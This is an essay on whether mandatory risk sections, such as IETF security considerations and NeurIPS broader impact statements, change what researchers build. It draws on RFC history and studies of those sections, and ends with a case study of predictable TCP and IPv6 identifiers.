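# Do mandatory risk sections change what machine learning researchers build and release?

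## What is required, and what would count as an effect

A risk section is a passage on possible harms that authors must include in a technical document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the Internet's technical standards, requires one on security in every document in its Request for Comments (RFC) series, where it publishes those standards. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors to add a statement on the consequences of their work for society. Other conferences, a research funding programme and companies that release AI models have had similar requirements. Supporters expect people who have to write about harm to build with more care, but the requirement may only lead them to write more.

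The content under such a heading varies a great deal. Anklesaria, McCahill and colleagues (1993) described Gopher, an early system for finding and fetching documents across the Internet, in a sixteen-page RFC. Its full security section reads, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

The specification of SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, has several pages on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) reprints a passage from them about blind copies as part of a worked example. To deliver a message, the sending program gives the server a list of recipients' addresses. That list includes people on blind copy, but the message headers, which every recipient can read, do not. Server software that copied the full list into the headers would expose them, so the first instruction to programmers is not to do this.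 Many do it anyway, and nobody can enforce the instruction. The passage therefore includes a fallback, in which the sending program delivers each blind copy separately, with a single address in the list. A server that copies that list into the headers then reveals the hidden recipient to nobody else.

The email text names a threat and recommends a design to address it, while the Gopher text does neither. But even the email text doesn't show whether requiring the section had an effect. Someone may have noticed the leak while writing the section, or engineers may have known about it for years and merely used the section to record their advice.

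### How an Internet standard gets approved

Anyone can propose a standard by posting an Internet-Draft, a public working document that expires after six months unless its authors revise it. If a working group on the subject is interested, its chairs ask whether the group wants to adopt the draft. If it does, the group edits the draft together. The group decides by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, which means that participants have addressed every objection, though they need not have accommodated it. According to slides that the IETF uses to train newcomers, five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, because the group weighs technical arguments rather than counting heads.

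When the chairs judge a draft ready, they send it to the steering group, whose members, called Area Directors, each oversee a field such as routing or security. The responsible Area Director reads it first and may return it. A Last Call to the whole community follows. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, sets its minimum length at two weeks for a proposed standard from a working group, and anyone may comment. The Area Directors then ballot. Any of them can enter a COMMENT, which doesn't hold up the draft, or a DISCUSS, which blocks it until the authors have dealt with the problem. After approval, an editor publishes the text as an RFC.

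Many RFCs, including Gopher's, are informational and set no standard. Those that do set standards have two ranks. The steering group usually doesn't require a working implementation for the lower rank, Proposed Standard, but an Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely used. A reviewer can therefore often object to a protocol before much of it has been built, when changing the design may take little more work than changing the text.

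### How a conference paper gets reviewed

Reviewers see a machine learning paper at a much later stage. The NeurIPS calendar for 2026 is typical. Full papers were due on 6 May (NeurIPS, 2026). The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) requires an anonymous paper of at most nine content pages, plus a checklist of fixed questions on matters such as reproducibility and societal impact. Organisers may desk-reject a paper that breaks the submission rules, which means rejecting it without a full review. Authors received their reviews on 22 July and had five days to write a rebuttal. They could then argue with the reviewers until 3 August. After that, according to the timetable for reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), the reviewers conferred for another week with the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the paper's review.

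Reviewers mostly judge technical merit, but they can also raise an ethics flag. The ICML 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional box for this. A reviewer who ticks it can say what expertise an ethics reviewer would need, for instance in discrimination or harmful applications, and explain the concern in free text.

Most of the difference from the IETF lies in what happens after a rejection. At the IETF, a blocking objection stays with the draft until the Area Director lifts it. When a conference rejects a paper, the authors submit it, revised or not, to the next conference, where the new reviewers may never learn that anyone raised an ethical concern and may not raise it again. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, point out that the first reviewers have leverage only while they can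 still change their scores.

Timing is the other difficulty. Nishi and colleagues observe that by the submission deadline, authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. A reviewer who objects to how they collected the data is asking them to start again.

### The case for making people write

Rescorla and Korver say the IETF's rule is meant to encourage authors to consider security in their designs and to inform readers of relevant security issues. The rule can achieve either one without the other. For example, an engineer who learns of a weakness from an RFC can guard against it even if the protocol's designers changed nothing.

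*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how such a requirement could work in machine learning. Researchers know the limits of their own methods, so they are well placed to foresee some misuses and failures before regulators can. They may then look for a way to reduce the harm or take their research in another direction, and policymakers who read the statement can act sooner. Over time, the habit could produce a generation of researchers who choose projects differently. This is plausible, but it depends on several steps, and Prunkl and colleagues report an experiment that tested an early one. Owen and Goldberg, working with a British research council, had nanoscience researchers submit a register of risks with their grant applications. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none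 addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they explained that they had no guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

The proposal that did most to bring the idea to computer scientists' attention relied on peer reviewers to enforce it. Twelve members of a young researchers' academy at the Association for Computing Machinery published it as a blog post in March 2018 and later reposted it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that computing papers routinely advertise benefits to society and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers wrote about treatments and ignored the side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable impacts,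 positive and negative, and support the discussion with citations. As a first threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media attention.

Hecht and colleagues expected this to change what people build. One outcome they list is that "Researchers will be incentivized to change the technologies they create". In one of their examples, a researcher invents a new system for crowdwork, the practice of paying many people online, often very little, to do small tasks. Ideally, she would design the system to counteract low pay. "Alternatively or additionally", she could state what new policy would have to accompany it, such as minimum wage laws that cover crowdwork.

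That alternative lets the researcher satisfy her reviewers with a paragraph on minimum wage law and leave the system unchanged. Hecht and colleagues also argued that conferences should keep publishing papers likely to do net harm, provided the authors are candid about it. They wanted the profession to judge researchers on their choice of projects, and reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for work likely to do net harm. A paper's author therefore has a direct incentive to describe the harm well, but any incentive to remove it comes from concern for reputation or discomfort at putting the harm in writing.

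### The worry about box-ticking

Critics and many supporters of mandatory statements fear that researchers will write them without thinking seriously about the risks. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a separate statement may teach researchers to see ethics as a "tick-box exercise" to complete after the research is done. They note that UK Research and Innovation, the British funding body, dropped a compulsory impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. They also warn that a statement that omits or understates a risk could do harm by giving readers a false sense of security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) supported compulsory statements but thought they would be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It wanted researchers to weigh the impacts before starting a project, but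 a requirement that applies at submission comes too late to make them do so for the paper they are submitting.

Researchers were divided. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people about the NeurIPS rule in its first year. One predicted that the statements would become "pro forma with time", since authors could look to earlier papers for "inspiration". Another valued the rule because it "forces researchers to reflect". Both attitudes existed from the start, but a survey of 50 volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media cannot show which was more common.

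Hecht and colleagues foresaw boilerplate, meaning standard wording that authors could move to another document unchanged. They discouraged it but thought it better than saying nothing. Whether they were right depends on the purpose of the rule, because boilerplate does very little to warn readers but might help establish a norm if authors go on to do more.

### Five levels of effect

A rule can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to consider five possible effects separately.

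| Level | What an observer would find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present | The document contains the section | Gopher's single sentence |
| 2. Specific | The section names a harm that belongs to this work | A warning about one particular misuse of a result |
| 3. Reframed | Authors change claims, limitations or the discussion of harms, and leave the work as it was | A narrower claim about where a method is reliable |
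| 4. Design or method changed | Authors change the protocol, model, data, evaluation or research procedure | Removing identifiers from a dataset |
| 5. Release changed | Authors change who can obtain the data, code or model, or on what terms | Giving a dataset only to approved researchers |

Two recent theoretical papers show how much the first two levels can differ. In their NeurIPS checklists, both answer "Yes" to the question of whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) justifies this answer by saying that the work is "mostly theoretical" and therefore raises no societal or ethical concern. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a specific risk, that someone could cite its mathematical bounds to certify a system as reliable for consequential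 reasoning and skip the task-specific tests that such a use needs. This useful warning reaches level 2 but shows no sign of a higher level, since the mathematics would presumably be the same without it.

Even level 1 takes some judgement. In 2020, NeurIPS allowed researchers with very theoretical papers to write that the requirement did not apply to them. To count how many did so, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, accepted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of those ambiguous. Some authors implied that no statement was necessary but then mentioned real applications.

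The dispute is about levels 4 and 5, which are substantive changes. Nishi and colleagues sort revisions in a similar way but put release in the same category as consent and oversight. Release deserves its own level because it can take far less work to change. Authors can restrict access to a finished dataset in an afternoon, while collecting it again with proper consent may take a year. A rule that takes effect late in a project is therefore likely to change releases more easily than designs.

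The levels also don't have to be reached in order. For example, an engineer may fix a flaw and never mention it, so the design changes but the risk section is empty.

### Why design and release changes are hard to attribute

Anyone with the document can check the first two levels. The higher levels need a comparison with what authors would have done without the rule, but there is rarely a group exempt from it, because a conference that introduces a requirement normally applies it to every submission at once. Comparing papers from before and after the rule does not help much, because the methods, the public controversies and the authors all change from year to year. A randomised experiment would give a better comparison. The NeurIPS programme chairs already run such experiments on the review process each year, and in principle they could require a risk section from a randomly chosen half of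 the authors. That experiment would still miss any effect that appears only in an author's next project.

Projects also change for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues, who compare rejected papers with later versions, acknowledge that the comparison shows what the authors changed but not why. Authors may alter a method because they accepted a criticism or because the project had changed direction anyway. Others reject the criticism but rewrite the paper for a different audience. Nishi and colleagues therefore treat a changed method as a necessary but not sufficient sign of influence, and they also read review histories and interviewed authors about their reasons.

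Records are much better for Internet standards than for machine learning. The IETF keeps its old drafts, mailing lists and minutes, so a patient reader can often trace an objection to the revision that addressed it, though the same engineer might have objected without a compulsory section. Of the three largest machine learning conferences, only ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews. NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only when the authors agree, so outsiders can study little besides accepted papers.

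Some effects cannot be found in any archive. If authors change a design before they first submit because they expect to have to write the section, the earliest version already contains the change and there is nothing to compare it with. If they abandon the project, there is no later version. Both gaps make a rule look less effective than it was, the opposite of the bias from the coincidental changes. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge the second gap in their own study. They could follow only papers that reappeared, so they may have underestimated how often an ethics flag changed the course of research.

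## Security considerations sections in Internet standards

Engineers added security sections to RFCs before any rule required them. Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, analysed 8,437 RFCs and found the first such section in RFC 1060, a 1990 list of protocol numbers. The whole section was the sentence "Security issues are not discussed in this memo". The Gopher RFC used the same sentence three years later.

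*Instructions to RFC Authors* (RFC 1543; Postel, 1993) introduced the rule in October 1993. Most of the document covers formatting, such as the limit of 72 characters per line. One sentence requires every RFC to have a section near the end that "discusses the security considerations of the protocol or procedures" it covers. Postel, who edited the series, did not explain what that discussion should contain. His appendix reprints an April Fools' memo about sending data by bird as a formatting sample, and the memo's security section recommends encryption for tactical use. Postel's own security section says only that the document "raises no security issues" and refers the reader to Section 6, which covers introductions, although the security rule is in Section 8.

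*Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel and Reynolds, 1997), published as RFC 2223, repeated the rule word for word and corrected the cross-reference. Some later documents date the rule to 1998, including *Methodology for Researching Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020), which cites RFC 2223 even though that appeared in 1997. McFadden and Mills may have been thinking of *Guide for Internet Standards Writers* (Scott, 1998), which appeared when the rule was nearly five years old and declared it "no longer acceptable" for a section to say only that nobody had considered security.

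How much credit the rule deserves depends on when security sections became common. Whitaker and colleagues found one in 27% of RFCs from before the rule and in 94% of those from the following decade. But they also found that the share rose from zero to over 90% within a single year, which they place immediately before the rule. They suggest either that the rule formalised an existing consensus or that RFC authors knew it was coming.

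Their own totals suggest an earlier date. Fewer than 500 RFCs appeared between RFC 1060 and RFC 1543, and 27% of all RFCs up to that point is more than 400 documents. Most authors must therefore have included the section from 1990 or soon after, too early to be anticipating the October 1993 rule. At level 1, the rule mostly confirmed what authors were already doing.

### From an empty heading to guidelines

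Rabkin, Doty and Mulligan (2010), in *Facilitate, don't mandate*, read 20 RFCs from 1996, three years after the rule requiring security considerations sections. Fifteen were on the standards track. Only three of the 20 contained any substantive discussion of security, and even those had just a few sentences, mostly general statements that problems might arise when people used the protocol.

In March 1997 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the Internet's technical design, held a 24-person security workshop at Bell Labs. In *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop*, Bellovin (1998) wrote that to get rid of the phrase "security issues are not discussed in this memo", the IETF had to tell authors what an acceptable analysis looked like. He doubted that the IETF had the people to do the work. Protocol designers often had "neither the time nor the interest nor the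 training", and the security specialists were volunteers whom nobody could order to help. He also wondered what would happen if a working group had spent years on a protocol and could make it secure only by changing its basic structure.

The workshop proposed more than a written section. Bellovin suggested that each working group's charter commit it to looking for threats, removing them from the protocol where possible, and then documenting and guarding against the rest. Authors would list the remaining threats and say which the protocol handled, which some other mechanism handled, which were irrelevant, and which nobody had addressed. If any threats were unaddressed, the document would have to warn people not to use the protocol where they might face them. The workshop also ruled out any protocol that relied on passwords sent over unencrypted channels.

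Full guidelines took another six years. R. Atkinson edited a first draft, which appeared in June 1997, and Rescorla and Korver posted their own draft in October 1999. The steering group (IESG) announced its approval in February 2003 (*Protocol Action*, 2003), and the guidelines were published that July as RFC 3552. By then, authors had been working under the one-sentence rule for almost ten years.

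### What the guidelines ask authors to cover

Rescorla and Korver open by conceding that earlier security considerations sections had been "relatively weak". Much of their document is a tutorial built around a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can do. They tell authors to assume that the attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. Such an attacker can read every message, delete or alter messages undetected, and forge messages that seem to come from a trusted machine.

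Against that background, authors must say which attacks are out of scope and why. For the attacks that are in scope, they must say which ones the protocol resists and which ones would succeed. They have to consider at least the following:

- eavesdropping;
- replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message, such as an order to buy shares, and sends it again;
- the insertion, deletion or modification of messages;
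- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker sits between two parties and poses as each to the other.

They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users.

Authors also cannot just say that people should run the protocol over a secure connection. They have to specify what protection that connection must give and how secure the combination would be. They cannot discuss only local networks and assume a firewall, because protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the open Internet. After describing the defences, they should explain what risk remains, for instance if someone steals the keys or programmers implement the protocol badly.

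The guidelines include a model passage on the Unix password system that is specific enough for an administrator to act on. According to the passage, passwords have at most eight characters, an attacker can capture them from network traffic or guess them with a program called crack, and delays between login attempts help only "to the extent that attackers are impatient".

Almost all of these requirements concern disclosure. Rescorla and Korver say that a protocol need not withstand every attack, so authors can comply fully by accurately describing a serious weakness. The main exception, covered in a short note, is that the steering group generally will not approve a standards-track protocol that lacks strong authentication (a reliable way to check who is at the other end), even if the risk section discloses the lack. The protocol can provide this authentication itself or depend closely on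 another protocol that does.

### The email example and Klensin's objection

Rescorla and Korver revised the security considerations section of the 2001 specification of SMTP, the email protocol, to show what a good section looks like. Whitaker and colleagues count 1,256 words in the original section and 2,638 in the revision.

Some of the additions are comments on existing advice. SMTP has a command, VRFY, that asks a server whether an address exists, and some sites disable it for security reasons. Rescorla and Korver point out that this may achieve little, since an attacker can often get the same answer by starting to send a message to that address. Other additions cover topics missing from the original, which mentioned that anyone could forge a sender but not that anyone able to watch the traffic could read the mail. Rescorla and Korver add this second risk and compare encrypting the network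 connection, the mail session, and the message itself as remedies. They also discuss spam, including blacklists of known spammers and of servers that forward mail for anyone.

The revised section gives readers much more information, but SMTP works exactly as before. John Klensin, who had edited the 2001 specification and was preparing its successor, based his objection mainly on this point. In *Security Considerations Issues for RFC 2821bis*, Klensin (2005) accepted that writing the section for a new protocol "may result in significant improvements to the protocol itself", but he thought it unlikely to have any significant effect on the design of one as old and widely used as SMTP. Paraphrasing one of the guidelines' authors, he wrote that SMTP's security issues are "essentially what they are".

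He also disagreed with some of the advice. The IETF's email specialists had repeatedly agreed to keep guidance on fighting spam out of the basic specification, and there was no consensus in favour of blacklists. Because threats change faster than mature protocols, he wanted the threat analysis in a separate document. He also worried that such a demanding section would discourage people from the unglamorous work of updating and consolidating old standards, which too few people were already doing.

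Klensin's distinction between new and mature protocols is persuasive as an argument about design, but less so for the rule's other purpose, informing readers. An administrator who runs a mail server benefits from knowing SMTP's weaknesses even if nobody can redesign the protocol. Klensin agreed that the analysis would be useful, so the dispute about informing readers was largely over which document should contain it.

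In his draft, he also checked a dozen Proposed Standards from the two years after the guidelines, none of them mainly about security, and found that few if any met all the requirements. He wrote that if they were representative, the guidelines had been "generally ignored", including by the steering group, which had approved the documents. A critic's convenience sample of twelve is weak evidence, but larger counts also suggest low compliance.

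### What the word counts show

Whitaker and colleagues divided the RFCs into three periods and measured the sections in each. To assess the breadth of discussion, they took ten topics from the headings of the guidelines' tutorial and searched each section for related keywords.

| | Before the rule | Between rule and guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
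| Average length of a section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
| Topics mentioned, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The researchers conclude that a simple but well-enforced rule had a large effect, and that the guidelines added to it. Sections did improve, but even after the guidelines, the average section touched on only 1.3 of the ten topics, which fits Klensin's impression. Many RFCs have little to do with security and wouldn't need to cover all ten, but 1.3 is still low given that the guidelines list seven kinds of attack every author must address.

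It's also doubtful that the 1993 rule caused the first increase. The middle column averages ten years in which the Internet went from a research network to a commercial one, and the 1996 sample, from early in that decade, contains almost nothing. *Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting* (Doty, 2015) also measured section lengths and found that they tended to be very short throughout the 1990s. Many grew longer over the following fifteen years, though plenty of minimal ones remained, and a 1993 rule is a poor explanation for such late growth. Rabkin and colleagues credit the rise of security as a research field and a profession, which supplied the IETF with participants who knew what to write.

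Doty compared the IETF with a body that had no such rule, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for websites and browsers. Nearly all RFCs since the early 1990s mention security, while the share of W3C documents that do has stayed at about 35%. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because a compulsory heading containing the word "security" guarantees a mention, so even Gopher's RFC would count.

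In Doty's figures, about a fifth of documents at each body mentioned privacy. Neither body required a privacy section. At the IETF, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (2013) makes the need for one depend on a document's content. If the IETF's engineers were simply more inclined to discuss such matters, we would expect their documents to mention privacy more often too. The rule requiring a security section therefore probably accounts for much of the difference on security, but only at level 1.

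McFadden and Mills examined whether the wording of security sections changed after major security incidents on the public Internet. They used two Python scripts to extract the sections from RFCs published since 2003, group them by year, drop common words and count the rest. They found "no significant re-wording", which could mean that authors were copying old text. However, yearly word counts are a crude measure, because an author who had learned from an attack might write a far better analysis using the same words as everyone else, such as "attacker", "message" and "authentication". McFadden and Mills offered the result only as an indication, in a draft that mainly proposes a fuller study with human readers.

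### When standard wording is appropriate

McFadden and Mills also counted how often the security sections cited each RFC. In 2004 the most cited was RFC 3410, an overview of the framework for managing network equipment. They suspected that some authors were giving "lip service" by citing another document's security section instead of writing an analysis.

This case has a more charitable explanation. Administrators monitor and configure routers and other devices with a protocol called SNMP. Each kind of device needs a list of the readings and settings available through SNMP, and the IETF has published a great many of these lists, called MIBs. The main danger with all of them is that someone without permission might use SNMP to read or change the settings. Bellovin's workshop report had already suggested standard wording for MIBs, to the effect that a MIB is a tool and not itself a threat,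 with a reference to the security analysis of SNMP. The template that the IETF later adopted refers readers to RFC 3410 and has blanks where authors must name the sensitive items in their own MIB and explain why they are sensitive.

Apart from the blanks, this is boilerplate by the definition used here, and it serves readers better than two hundred different wordings of the same thing would. It works because the risk comes from the shared protocol. But a short section with nothing new in it looks much the same whether or not its authors checked for other risks.

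Whitaker and colleagues describe a poor security section in RFC 8342, a 2018 standard on how network devices store their configuration. The standard wrongly stated that its design had no security impact. Other researchers showed that the design made a denial-of-service attack possible. In networks run by a central controller, the controller stores rules for handling traffic, and the standard didn't specify which component should remove expired rules. The security section was 115 words long, almost exactly the median for security sections in RFCs, and nothing about its length or format would have alerted a reviewer.

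### How the IETF enforces the rule

Enforcement begins with software. Doty explains that the templates for writing Internet-Drafts already contain the heading and that the submission tools check for it. The IETF's *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) also lists the section as required. These checks explain how compliance reached 99%, but a program that checks only for the heading would accept Gopher's sentence.

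Volunteers in a group called the Security Directorate later review the contents of drafts assigned to them. One participant told Doty that free lunches had helped to attract the first members, and that the group had enough momentum to continue once it was organised. The volunteers' reviews support the Area Directors, who can block a draft with a DISCUSS. Two of the Area Directors are responsible for security, and an interviewee called them "a force to be reckoned with". Another said that not everyone thinks about security, but "as soon as you don't, you get called out".

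Whitaker and colleagues matched almost 126,000 draft versions to their documents. In roughly half of the documents that became RFCs, the amount of security text started low and stayed low. In the other half, it grew gradually as the draft neared completion. Reviewers asking for more could explain this growth, but so could authors leaving the topic until the protocol was nearly finished. The researchers caution that nobody can analyse the security of features that don't exist yet.

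LDAP is a clearer case of the steering group's power changing a protocol. Programs use it to look people up in an organisation's directory, and version 3 also let them change the entries. But the 1997 specification, RFC 2251, didn't require software to support any secure way of checking who was making the change. The steering group approved it but added a note at the front discouraging people from deploying the update functions until another standard fixed this. That standard, RFC 2829, followed in 2000 and required software that used passwords to support a login method that never sends the password itself across the network.

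This approval was conditional, but it still led to a level 4 change, because software written to the new standard had to do something that the old one had left optional. The steering group objected to the protocol itself, so a fuller security section in RFC 2251 would not have resolved the objection.

### The section or the power to block

The history suggests that the heading alone did very little. For most of the 1990s, authors included it but wrote almost nothing under it. The content improved when the IETF had more people who understood security, guidelines for them to apply, and Area Directors willing to delay a document.

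The conditions that affect design most directly also don't depend on anyone writing a section. They include the workshop's ban on unencrypted passwords and the steering group's insistence on strong authentication. By 2014 the expectation was broader. Tschofenig (2014) wrote in a slide on security in IETF design that one "realistically cannot" standardise a new protocol without protections such as confidentiality and authentication, or a strong argument for leaving them out. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF decided that designers must take such surveillance into account and, Doty notes, that no separate section on it was necessary.

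Power doesn't help much without expertise, though. Rabkin and colleagues compare two US government departments that had to write privacy assessments for identity documents containing radio chips. The State Department wrote a single page on its new passports and missed the danger that they could broadcast the holder's identity at a distance. It partly fixed the problem only after outside experts objected. Homeland Security used its assessment of a similar document to identify threats and consider other designs. Rabkin and colleagues attribute the State Department's failure to a lack of specialists and too much trust in industry assurances.

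There is still a reasonable case for requiring the section. A reviewer can check a stated assumption far more easily than one left implicit in the design. Whitaker and colleagues cite the login protocol for 5G mobile networks, which comes from a standards body that does not require such a section. Researchers who analysed the protocol had to read hundreds of pages to work out its security goals, and they presented a short statement of those goals as a substantial contribution. An author who expects a tough review may also find and fix a problem while drafting the section, and no archive would record that change.

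Separating the effect of a mandatory section from that of the power to block a standard would require standards written under one and not the other. The W3C comes close, since it has no compulsory section but its Director can hold a specification back until a concern is addressed. However, Doty compared what the two bodies wrote, not how secure their designs turned out to be. Whitaker and colleagues think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish whether better sections lead to more secure products, because so much depends on how well programmers implement a standard. On the available evidence, giving people who understand security the power to block a standard explains more of the design changes than the section does, though the section makes their work easier.

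The guidelines have changed little since 2003. Whitaker and colleagues listed attacks and defences that the guidelines omit, including multi-factor authentication and attacks that exploit processor flaws. McFadden and Mills wanted a survey of existing sections before anyone rewrote the advice. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) re-examined the guidelines' assumptions about attackers. In 2023 the IETF amended the guidelines on one point, with RFC 9416, after designers had for decades given protocols identifiers that an attacker could predict.

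## Predictable protocol identifiers, a flaw the required section did not prevent

The 2023 amendment concerns transient numeric identifiers, which are numbers that software picks as it runs to tell one packet, connection or device from others of the same kind. One example is the initial sequence number in TCP, the protocol that much of the Internet uses to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order, and each side picks its starting number when a connection opens.

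Opening a connection takes three messages. The client sends its starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends its own, and the client acknowledges the server's. An attacker can put someone else's address on the first message, but the server then replies to that address, so the attacker never sees the server's number. The attacker has to guess it to send the third message, so the number works like a password against this attacker, although nobody designed it as one.

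### From four billion guesses to one

Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, showed how easy the guess was on 4.2BSD, a popular version of Unix. A 4.2BSD machine let users on trusted machines run commands without a password, and it recognised those machines only by their addresses. It took the starting number for each connection from a single counter, which rose by 128 every second and by 64 after each connection. An attacker could open an ordinary connection, note its starting number, add 64, and use the result to open a second connection in a trusted machine's name. The trusted machine would normally reject the 4.2BSD machine's unexpected reply, breaking the connection, but the attacker could prevent this by first flooding the trusted machine with connection requests. The 4.2BSD machine would then run the attacker's commands, though the attacker couldn't see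 their output.

TCP's specification called for a much faster counter, with about 250,000 steps a second. Bellovin's 1989 paper, *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, showed that this would not have been enough. The counter moves only 2,500 steps in 10 milliseconds, so an attacker who can predict a message's round-trip time to within 10 milliseconds has only 2,500 values to choose among. Bellovin allowed five seconds for each attempt, or 720 attempts an hour. If there are N equally likely values, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

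| How the server picks its number | Values to guess among | Chance of success within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 32-bit numbers | 4,294,967,296 | About 1 in 6 million |
| Specified counter, timing known to 10 milliseconds | 2,500 | 25% |
| Specified counter, timing known to 1 millisecond | 250 | 94% |
| 4.2BSD counter | Usually 1 | Nearly certain at the first attempt |

The middle rows leave out the server's processing time, which varies from one request to the next. Bellovin thought this variation gave the server a considerable advantage, but warned that faster computers would reduce that advantage and better networks would improve the attacker's odds.

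### Sixteen years from repair to standard

Choosing the numbers at random would stop the guessing, but many systems descended from 4.2BSD rely on the numbers rising from one connection to the next to reopen a recently closed connection without confusing old data with new. Some systems instead added random amounts to the counter. CERT/CC, a centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, cautioned in 2001 that attackers could still use statistics to narrow down the possible numbers.

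Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, proposed keeping the clock and adding a secret offset for each connection:

initial sequence number = M + F(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret key)

M is a clock that advances every four microseconds, and the ports are numbers that identify the program at each end. F is a keyed hash, which scrambles its inputs into an offset that nobody can compute without the key. An attacker who connects from their own address learns M plus the offset for that address. The trusted machine's address produces an unrelated offset, so the attacker has to guess among 4.3 billion values. For any one pair of endpoints the offset stays the same, so the numbers still rise with the clock. The repair doesn't help against someone who can read the number from the traffic, and Bellovin called it "a palliative measure" to use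 until cryptographic authentication was widespread.

His proposal appeared in May 1996, sixteen months after a public report of a real attack of this kind. It was only informational, so it did not change the TCP standard. In March 2011, Gont and Bellovin (2011), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, were still telling an IETF meeting that an outsider could trivially predict the numbers the standard method produced. Gont and Bellovin (2012), *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks*, made the fix a Proposed Standard in February 2012, 27 years after Morris described the attack. The main TCP specification adopted it in August 2022. OpenBSD, another Unix system, began randomising its sequence numbers much sooner, in July 1996.

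The original TCP specification dates from 1981, so its flaw isn't evidence against a rule introduced in 1993. The long delay does show a limit of that rule, which applied to new documents and didn't require anyone to revisit old ones.

### The same mistake after 1993

Other specifications with similar flaws did appear under the rule. In *Unfortunate History of Transient Numeric Identifiers* (RFC 9414, 2023), Gont and Arce trace six kinds of identifier over four decades. They find that some specifications left the choice of number to programmers, who often used a simple counter, while others recommended or required an unsafe method. In other cases the specification gave good advice and programmers ignored it. The table shows five of the six kinds.

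| Identifier | Flawed specification | Written under the 1993 rule? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP initial sequence number | RFC 793 (1981) | No | Repair standardised in 2012 |
| DNS query number | RFC 1035 (1987) | No | Random choice required from 2009 |
| IPv6 packet identification | RFC 1883 (1995), RFC 2460 (1998) | Yes | Advice to use a counter removed in 2017 |
| IPv6 interface identifier | RFC 2073 (1997), RFC 2374 (1998), RFC 4291 (2006) | Yes | Safer method recommended in 2017 |
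| NTP reference identifier | RFC 5905 (2010) | Yes | Proposed repair abandoned |

IPv6 is the newer version of the protocol that moves packets across the Internet. When a packet is too large, the sender splits it into fragments and labels them with the same Identification number so that the receiver can reassemble them. The first full IPv6 specification required only that the number differ from others recently used between the same two addresses. It suggested generating the numbers with a counter and let programmers use one counter for all destinations.

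*Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 1995) had a security section, as the rule required. The section is a single sentence that tells readers to use two other standards, one for authenticating packets and one for encrypting them. It doesn't mention the Identification number. The two standards address the real risk that someone might read or forge packets, but not what a shared counter reveals. If the counter rises by one for each packet, anyone who can get two packets from the machine can work out how many it sent in between, even if every packet is encrypted.

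An attacker can use a predictable counter to find open ports on another machine, as well as to measure how busy a machine is. In December 1998 Salvatore Sanfilippo described the "idle scan", which used the equivalent counter in IPv4, the older version of the protocol. The attacker finds an idle machine with a predictable counter and sends the target a connection request that carries the idle machine's address. If the target accepts connections on that port, it replies to the idle machine, which sends a packet rejecting the reply and so raises its own counter. The attacker then checks the counter to learn whether the port is open, without contacting the target from their own address.

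Deering and Hinden therefore have a partial defence. In 1995 Morris's attack was ten years old and the danger of predictable counters in TCP was well known, but nobody had yet published this use of the Identification number. Their 1998 revision, which kept the advice, appeared in the same month as Sanfilippo's discovery. A very careful security analysis might still have applied the lesson from TCP to this field.

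The IETF's later decisions are harder to excuse. A draft from December 2011 proposed to amend the IPv6 standard with binding requirements for these numbers. The working group adopted it in 2013 but downgraded it to informational in 2014, which removed the requirements. When the IETF revised the main specification in 2017, it dropped the suggestion to use a counter and referred readers to the informational document for better methods. The danger was documented in detail by then, but the IETF still imposed no security requirement for choosing the number.

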